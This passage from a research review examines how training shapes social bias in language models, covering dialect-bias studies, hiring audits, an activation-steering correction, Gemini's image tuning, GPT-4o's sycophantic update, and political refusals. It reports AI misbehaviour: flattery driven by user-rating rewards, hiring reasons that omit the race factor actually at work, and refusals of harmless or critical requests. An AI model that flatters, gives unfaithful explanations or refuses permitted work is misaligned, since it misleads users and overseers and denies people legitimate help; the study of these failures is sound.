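In the preprint, the researchers say that the comparison isolates the effects of feedback training, but OpenAI's method also included supervised fine-tuning on written answers, and the comparison doesn't rule out differences in pretraining. It also includes only one model of each kind. The statistical tests compare nine prompts for one model with nine for the other, so they show whether the result depends on the wording of the prompt, not whether it would recur in another pair of models.

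With so few prompts, a real change could fail to reach statistical significance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in covert stereotype strength that runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 63%. For covert favourability, the interval runs from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.58, and for overt favourability, from a gain of 0.85 points to a gain of 1.68. The data are therefore consistent with a modest covert improvement, but not with one as large as the overt improvement.

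Hofmann and colleagues say in their discussion that models trained with human feedback exhibit stronger covert prejudice, but their own test found no significant increase. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened because the overt ones improved. They did find evidence that covert prejudice was stronger in larger models, but model size is separate from feedback training.

### Training the models directly

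A better test is to measure one base model before and after training it on feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Aligning to What?*, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons and three methods: DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO, like DPO, learns directly from comparisons, but it doesn't measure the model's distance from a starting model. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. The team also trained Mistral 7B, but only with DPO.

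Before any of this training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral traits with SAE. This differs from the uniformly negative pattern in Hofmann's models, but it is still unequal treatment. All three methods left the pattern largely intact, although ORPO changed it somewhat more than the others. Training for three passes through the data instead of one also left it largely intact, as did DPO on two other preference datasets, one built specifically for safety. Nearly every model associated AAE with less prestigious jobs when the AAE and SAE tweets were unrelated. Mistral began with different associations from Llama 3 and also kept most of them.

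Covert bias also survives training with ORPO, which has no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason it survives feedback training. A simpler explanation is that the preference comparisons don't train the model to change how it judges dialects.

Some trait scores did change after DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. The table shows the average change. A positive number means the adjectives as a whole moved towards AAE, or towards Black people when the prompt named race.

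| Model and training | Matched tweets | Unrelated tweets | Race named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +0.175 | −0.026 | −0.365 |
| Llama 3, with supervised fine-tuning first | +0.053 | +0.044 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3, comparisons translated into AAE | +0.157 | +0.257 | +0.007 |
| Llama 3, half of the comparisons in AAE | +0.106 | +0.143 | −0.091 |
| Mistral | +0.044 | −0.028 | −0.116 |

These averages measure how far the scores moved, not whether prejudice increased, because a general shift towards AAE raises the score for "brilliant" as well as "lazy". For Llama 3 and Mistral, the largest shifts came when the prompt named race, which fits the earlier finding that overt bias is easier to change. But overt bias didn't improve as it had in GPT-3.5. In all of Barnhart's models, the traits most associated with African Americans remained unfavourable on average when the prompt named race. The overt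 measurements are less certain than the covert ones, because covert tests can use thousands of tweets, while overt tests rely on the few words that name a racial group.

When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on 100,000 instruction examples before DPO, DPO changed its overt and covert bias much less. Barnhart and colleagues say that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. If that holds generally, it matters a great deal, because developers normally fine-tune before they train on preferences. However, the experiment covers only one model and one fine-tuning dataset. The smaller changes could also mean that the fine-tuned model already gave the preferred kind of answer and had less to learn from DPO.

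The researchers also tried exposing Llama 3 to more AAE. They had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of Anthropic's comparisons into the dialect, then trained one model on the translations alone and another on an even mixture. Both models' scores moved towards AAE, more so with the translations alone, but the overall pattern persisted. This is unsurprising, because a comparison between two AAE answers teaches the model which answer is better, not that a speaker of AAE should be judged the same as a speaker of SAE. A more useful example would show the model the same remark in both dialects and reward it for judging the speakers alike.

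Training with real reward models could even make the bias worse, because their rewards can depend on dialect. According to Haq and Saldías, Mire and colleagues found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American language and often scored them lower than equivalent texts closer to white mainstream English.

One result supports a less pessimistic conclusion. Barnhart and colleagues also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version, which went through far more training than they could run themselves. With matched tweets, its scores varied less between favourable and unfavourable traits than perhaps any other version's. Nearly all the traits were more associated with SAE. The researchers interpret this as a new bias, but a shift that affects both "brilliant" and "lazy" doesn't clearly favour either group, so Meta's training may have reduced the covert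 stereotype. Nobody outside Meta can tell which part of that training caused the change.

The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they acknowledge that full training might have had a larger effect. Their experiments are good evidence that ordinary preference data doesn't remove dialect prejudice from a small model, but they don't rule out that some other feedback training would.

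### Word sorting and relative choices

Dialect suits this kind of test because a writer can express the same message in two dialects. Religion and age are harder to signal without naming them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025; this Bai is not the Anthropic researcher) instead named the groups, or used names typical of them, but hid the purpose of the question.

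Their method adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Reaction time isn't a useful measure for a model, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", beside each. The bias score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women, plus the share of Ben's that fit the stereotype of men, minus one. It is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time and 0 if the labels are unrelated to it.

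In the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and several versions of Llama 2, and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly, but when asked to sort words between "white" and "black", it gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative ones to "black", for a score of 1. When sorting school subjects between "boy" and "girl", it typically gave five of seven sciences to the boy and five of seven humanities to the girl, for a score of about 0.43.

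The result for race probably overstates prejudice against people. "Black" and "white" are also colours long associated with bad and good, and a list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words encourages the model to split it in half. Replacing "black" with African names shrank the bias but didn't eliminate it. An aligned model may not represent "black" as referring to race in such a list, and measurements inside models can test this.

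Bai and colleagues also had the models write short profiles of two people and then assign them to two roles. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Each role had to go to somebody, so neither answer looked offensive, and a bias appeared only over many trials. Across the eight models, decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups more often than chance, though the effect was weaker than in the word test and had exceptions, such as a preference for gay candidates. The models declined to answer in about 20% of the decision tests, so refusal training prevented only some of the biased choices.

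The study had no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training reduced these associations. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models showed clear favouritism towards their own group and hostility towards outsiders, while only some of the models with further training did. Post-training may therefore weaken certain biases even when the prompt names no demographic group, though "we" and "they" may be easier for safety training to cover than a dialect.

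### Judging two speakers side by side

Employers often rank candidates against each other, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether direct comparison makes dialect bias worse. It used the same matched tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, but asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits instead of measuring the probabilities of adjectives. The model rated each tweet separately in one condition and rated the AAE and SAE versions together in the other. The table gives average ratings from the second condition, with SAE first and AAE second.

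| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |

All three models had been post-trained, and all generally rated the AAE tweets worse in both conditions. Rating the tweets together widened most of the gaps. The researchers measured each gap with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. DeepSeek-V3's *d* values were 52% higher on average when it rated the tweets together.

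Some of these gaps reflect style as much as prejudice. The models rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them, and the largest gaps in separate ratings were in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. Someone might reasonably call a tweet that ends "nite nite" less sophisticated than one that ends "Night night", but that difference in style doesn't justify rating it lazier or more stupid.

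The size of the effect also depends on the model. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show more covert bias in side-by-side ratings. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when they were shown alone but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. It also often gave different ratings when the researchers repeated the same request.

Labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE further widened the side-by-side gaps in GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that safety training has not solved overt bias either, contrary to the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found. The two results are less contradictory than they seem because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and asked about people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about a piece of writing. Post-training may teach a model to praise Black Americans without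 teaching it anything about the status of their dialect.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to give the AAE version of each tweet the same rating it had given the SAE version when it saw that version alone. This method, counterfactual fine-tuning, supplies the comparison that ordinary preference data lacks. It reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, although the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model rated tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model not to let dialect influence its evaluation sometimes worked better, but less reliably.

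Even training aimed directly at the bias therefore failed to carry over to a slightly different question format. A developer with more data could train on both formats, but would still have to anticipate every other situation in which dialect might influence a judgement.

### Dialect against a stated profile

Haq and Saldías tested how models treat the user, whereas the studies above tested how models judge a third person. They asked two open models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a profile, such as a Black man who works as a sales executive. Others had no profile, but their instruction was in AAE or in Singlish, the English of Singapore. A control had no profile and used neither AAE nor Singlish.

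Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence far more often for users with a Black profile than for those with a white one. It usually asked for the full prompt instead, and only 38 of the 1,743 failures across all conditions were outright refusals. Haq and Saldías call the low failure rate for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect does not trigger safety training that reacts to explicit identity.

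Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Gemma gave 630 evasive answers with the Black profile and 116 with AAE, compared with 95 for plain standard English and no profile. It was therefore about as evasive with AAE as with the control, and the big difference came from stating a profile. Singlish, with 16 evasive answers, was the only dialect that clearly drew fewer than plain English. The researchers found that answers to dialect users were slightly more negative in tone than answers to users with profiles, but the effects were small. The researchers had also written the dialect instructions themselves, with help from a language model.

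Naming a group can make the service worse. Chehbouni and colleagues found that their copy of GPT-2, trained on Anthropic's comparisons, refused most harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans. A guardrail that reacts to group names can therefore overreact when a user states an identity and miss prejudice when the user only implies one.

### Whether associations predict decisions

The tasks are artificial, since no court would convict someone because of a tweet about a bad dream. When a model must choose without real evidence, even a faint association can decide the answer, but a full CV or a witness statement might outweigh it. Hofmann and colleagues accept that they constructed the details of their tasks, and they oppose using language models to decide trials. They reply that companies already use AI to select staff, sometimes by analysing applicants' social-media posts, so dialect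 could affect real decisions today. This doesn't establish how much dialect would change those decisions.

The evidence that associations carry over into decisions is mixed. GPT-3.5 had strongly negative associations with AAE but no significant tendency to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In Bai's tests, larger models showed more bias when sorting words but not when making decisions. But Bai and colleagues found that their word test predicted biased decisions better than older measures based on a model's internal representations of words. Kondapally's side-by-side ratings suggest that ranking candidates, as many real selections do, can enlarge a small difference. Kondapally and colleagues caution that these ratings don't translate directly into outcomes, since a person may review the model's recommendations.

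The models' age is another reason for caution. The two studies from June 2026 tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and the evidence on GPT-4 and Claude 3 is older still. Post-training has changed a lot since then, and Llama 3 Instruct's flatter pattern is a hint that heavier training can change the results. Outsiders can't easily repeat the original test on the newest closed models, because it requires the probabilities of particular words, which companies often withhold. The companies have those probabilities and could run the test before each release.

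For hiring, researchers can avoid most of the artificiality by submitting complete CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. These audits have sometimes found a bias in the opposite direction.

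## Audits and failures of deployed models

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one experiment in Boston and Chicago, applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeats the experiment with language models in place of employers.

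### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model received one application at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

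The race gap is the percentage of white applicants the model accepted minus the percentage of Black applicants it accepted. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A second test compared men with women in the same way, using 48,048 pairs.

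In the table, a positive gap favours white applicants or men, and a negative gap favours Black applicants or women. A gap marked "n.s." is not statistically significant.

| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points | Race pairs with a split decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
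| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | No result | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
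| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white applicants and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants and four had no significant race gap. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are weak, because one or two small gaps among 14 models could reach significance by chance. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

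These gaps are small in percentage points, but their importance depends on how selective a model is. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, rejecting about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of applicants, roughly 28% of women and 22% of men.

A model can have a gap near zero and still be influenced by names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 7.4% of race pairs, a higher share than for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its split decisions favoured each group about equally often. It may have reacted to particular names for reasons unrelated to race, or its answers may be unstable when an application is borderline. An average gap between groups doesn't measure this arbitrariness, even though some people lose an interview because of it.

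### Whether post-training caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first moved models from the pro-white patterns of their pretraining data to a preference for minority names, and then, as methods matured, toward neutrality. This is plausible in RLHF theory because feedback that slightly favours one answer can reverse a model's initial preference. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points.

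An audit of this kind gives good evidence of the size and direction of a bias, because the two applications differ only in the name, but little evidence of its cause. Between 2023 and 2026, developers changed their pretraining data, model sizes and post-training methods. The newer pretraining data could itself have shifted the base models, for example if it contained more discussion of hiring discrimination or more text written by earlier chatbots. Gao and colleagues tested no base models, so they cannot separate these explanations.

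They also had only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had already been trained with human feedback. If post-training caused the reversal, it must have been through a later change to post-training, not the use of human feedback itself. The comparison within Meta's Llama family is also inconclusive. Gao and colleagues suggest that size may explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured Black applicants much more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but the two models also come from different releases.

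Another audit casts doubt on a sharp change between 2023 and 2024. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Across all seven models combined, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV. Models of that generation could therefore already favour women, at least with different CVs and a different question. The pooled figure doesn't contradict Gao's result for GPT-3.5-turbo, but it means that model does not represent its whole generation well.

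A direct test would give the same applications to a base model and each later version of it. Outsiders can run this test only on models whose developers publish the intermediate versions.

### Hired more often, paid less

Gerszberg and colleagues used 120 real CVs from 24 fields and asked, in separate questions, how qualified each applicant was on a scale of 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. They signalled gender with typical male and female names in one set of tests and with neutral names followed by pronouns in another.

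The models generally rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. In consulting, the most unequal field, Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all fields, the difference was less than 3 cents. An audit of callbacks alone would have missed the pay gap. Since a model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another, it makes sense to call a bias "reversed" only for a particular decision.

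The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt, but neither reliably reduced bias. One asked the model to explain its answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Asking for reasons made the models between 15% and 40% less likely to hire anyone. With GPT-3.5, applicants' pronouns had no significant effect on their chance of being hired under the plain prompt (*p* = 0.26), but the effect became highly significant once the prompt mentioned diversity. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when a prompt suggests a risk of bias. Ganguli and colleagues had seen a similar effect in Anthropic's largest model, which went from favouring white students to favouring Black students when told to avoid bias.

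### Realistic details bring back the gap

Earlier researchers had found that an instruction not to discriminate could nearly eliminate race and gender gaps in hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held for prompts more like those an employer would write. They used real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and included one of four anti-bias instructions in every test. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

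The models treated the groups almost equally in the simple version of the prompt, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points with the added details. Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described a job at Meta. The same description produced race gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever the details produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

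The size of the gap was hard to predict. It disappeared when the three commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but came back when Karvonen and Marks added the 10% limit. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under the limit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page were causing the gap, but it stayed about the same when they deleted those phrases.

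The anti-bias instructions may have contributed to the bias, since all the realistic results were obtained with them. They cannot be the whole cause, because the same instructions produced almost no gap in the simple tests. They may have had a different effect once the model had to choose among many applicants for a specific company.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o as a reader, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the applicant's race or gender changed the decision for 63 CVs, but the reasoning never mentioned either in those cases. An employer who checked the system for bias by reading its explanations would have missed it.

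Removing names from applications may not help either. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, using historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse and mostly white ones such as Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The colleges differ in more than race, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race, but the next experiment supports that explanation.

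### Correcting the model's internal states

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these states, and a state's position along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that represented race and gender and set every applicant's position along them to the same value.

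To find the direction for race, they gave the model short invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged its internal states for each group. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of one to get the direction *u*. They repeated the procedure for gender and for every layer.

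Each group's average state has a position along *u*, and the midpoint between these two positions is the target, *b*. While the model reads an application, the correction replaces each internal state *v* with

*v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the average position is 3 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 2. An application at 2.9 and another at 1.2 both move to 2, and everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. A simpler correction that removed the direction entirely, by moving every state to 0, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

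The midpoint correction reduced the gaps in all four open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also shrank the gap between applicants from different colleges, even though the researchers had built the race direction from scenarios that never used colleges as a signal. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used that inference.

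The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models were already fair, it changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

The correction does not change the model's weights, so the gap would return if someone switched it off. Karvonen and Marks did not try to erase everything the model associates with race or gender. The correction also requires access to the model's internal states, so a company could apply it to its own closed model, but an employer who rents that model could not. Someone must also specify in advance which groups to protect. The researchers compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates, and most of their prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

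### Order and scoring

Another audit found that an employer's choice of question format can matter more than applicants' names. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, removing required qualifications from some and adding extra ones to others so they knew which CV in a pair was stronger. They tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-oss-120b.

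In comparisons of two CVs, all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. When choosing from four CVs, the models were most likely to pick the best one if it came last. An employer could reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders, at twice the cost.

The researchers then added names to the CVs, comparing surnames from India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting, though a few individual scores differed widely. GPT-oss-120b gave one CV 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a CV 23 points higher under a protected surname. Roy and colleagues chose these examples afterwards from a large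 number of scores, so they show instability more than prejudice. They resemble GPT-5.4-mini's split decisions in Gao's audit, which also cancelled out on average.

Their results also show a weakness in tests that only accept "yes" or "no". Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered MiniMax-M3's score for it from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. Such tests can therefore also miss a bias that would change the outcome when an employer ranks applicants by score.

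These researchers all tested models directly, but employers usually buy products built on them. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A finding that recent models tend to favour Black and female applicants is of little use in judging that case, because the result depends on the product's model, prompt and scoring rule.

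Audits also go out of date. The GDELT Project's undated post *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes reporting biases to developers and seeing some of them fixed within hours. Slightly different wording often brought the same bias back, and later updates sometimes undid the fix. The post gives no data, so it cannot show how common this is, but it is a good reason to repeat an audit after every update and to vary the wording of the questions.

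### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that its image generator drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

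In that explanation, Google blamed two mistakes. Its "tuning" to make Gemini show a range of people did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. The fault therefore lay in a guardrail rather than the pretraining data. The type of error supports Google's admission, since historical pictures of Vikings would hardly teach a model to draw them as Gemini did.

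Google did not say what it had tuned. It might have trained the image model further, trained the chatbot that passes requests to it, or added instructions about diversity to users' requests. These would all produce similar pictures, so outsiders could not tell from the output which it had done. Google also published no comparison with the untuned generator, so it is not known what that version would have drawn. Google presumably expected it to show too little variety, in which case the tuning masked one bias by adding another.

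### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

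OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to post-training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

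An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while users' ratings score it two points higher. If the main signal counts for 60% of the reward and the ratings for 40%, the flattering answer's advantage is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 points. The main signal still penalises flattery as much as before, but the combined reward is now higher for the flattering answer. With β = 10, training towards the optimum would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by e², or about seven.

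OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. The user trial was a poor safeguard in this case because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the problem.

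OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and then restored the previous version of GPT-4o over about 24 hours. The rollback is the best evidence that the update, rather than pretraining alone, caused this much flattery, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes may have combined, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse. It did not publish separate tests of each change. The base model may already have had a tendency to flatter, which the new reward amplified.

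### Refusing to criticise restrictive governments

Guardrails sometimes work unevenly on the kind of request they were meant for. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with political criticism. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

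On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
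| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap appeared only when the models were asked to write something critical. They refused 41% of requests for opinions for both groups of countries, and nearly all requests about violence regardless of the country.

The Board ran its tests through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, switched off the extra safety filters those services offer, and used a system prompt to tell the model to follow instructions exactly. No answer was marked as blocked by a filter. The refusals therefore probably came from the models' weights, although the Board could not rule out hidden restrictions by the developers.

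It is much less certain which stage of training is responsible. The Oversight Board lists biased training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, and says it cannot choose between them. Fortune (2026) reported the findings alongside evidence that Chinese state media has entered training data and influenced models' answers. But ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) points out that this research found more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, and the Board asked all its questions in English. The results for Google's two models slightly favour post-training as the cause. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, even though the two probably share much of their pretraining data.

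The models' explanations also do not establish why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes responded that it would not make protest material about any political leader, yet it made all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. A model can give a plausible reason that did not cause its refusal, just as the hiring models gave plausible reasons that left out race.

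The results for Taiwan suggest that speech laws do not fully explain the refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to avoid subjects that are sensitive in relation to China, whatever the local law. Some refusals may also reflect concern for users' safety, since a protester in Saudi Arabia risks far more than one in Chile. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits the safety explanation. The Board, which sent its requests from Australia, objects that such refusals also stop someone there from criticising a foreign government.

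### DeepSeek-R1, in the app and outside it

DeepSeek-R1 is a rare case in which outsiders can test a model separately from the filters in its company's app, because anyone can download the weights and run them. The Board used R1 outside DeepSeek's app, with the cloud service's filters off, and the model still refused 30% of requests to criticise restrictive governments. This result supports Lin's point that the weights also produce refusals.

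That figure covers five countries, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the same refusal rate, so the figure isn't a measure of Chinese censorship. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's comparison gives clearer evidence because it focuses on Chinese politics. They put 145 sensitive political questions to four Chinese and five Western models, and the Chinese models refused far more often, according to *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026). But Chinese and Western models differ in both pretraining data and post-training, so a model's nationality alone doesn't show which stage caused the difference.

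Lin attributes the refusals in R1's weights to instruction tuning and RLHF under rules set by the Chinese state. R1 can stop its step-by-step reasoning when a sensitive question appears during an ordinary task, which looks more like a trained reaction than a lack of knowledge.

Outside groups have removed R1's refusals by changing its weights while preserving most of what the model knows. This does not prove where the refusals came from, because fine-tuning on new answers could also override behavior learned in pretraining. A model that no longer refuses may still describe Chinese politics in the terms of its pretraining text, which DeepSeek has not released. To find out how much of the slant comes from pretraining and how much from later training, researchers would need to compare R1's answers with those of its base model on questions that both can answer.

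## Controlled experiments: at which stage of training a bias arises

Audits seldom reveal the cause of a bias, because finished models differ in several ways. An experiment can identify the cause only if it changes one stage of training and holds the rest fixed. Testing one model before and after post-training helps, but it doesn't show whether a different base model would have ended up with the same bias after the same post-training. To find that out, researchers have to give different base models identical post-training.

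Researchers also have to repeat each run with different random seeds, because with only one run per condition they can't tell a real effect from chance variation.

Ideally, researchers would pretrain the same model on several corpora and then fine-tune every copy identically, but few can afford to. Most start from existing base models, which differ in more than their training text.

### When stereotypes appear

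Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders can trace when a bias arises. Yahia and colleagues tested 92 versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute, from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and measured how often the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

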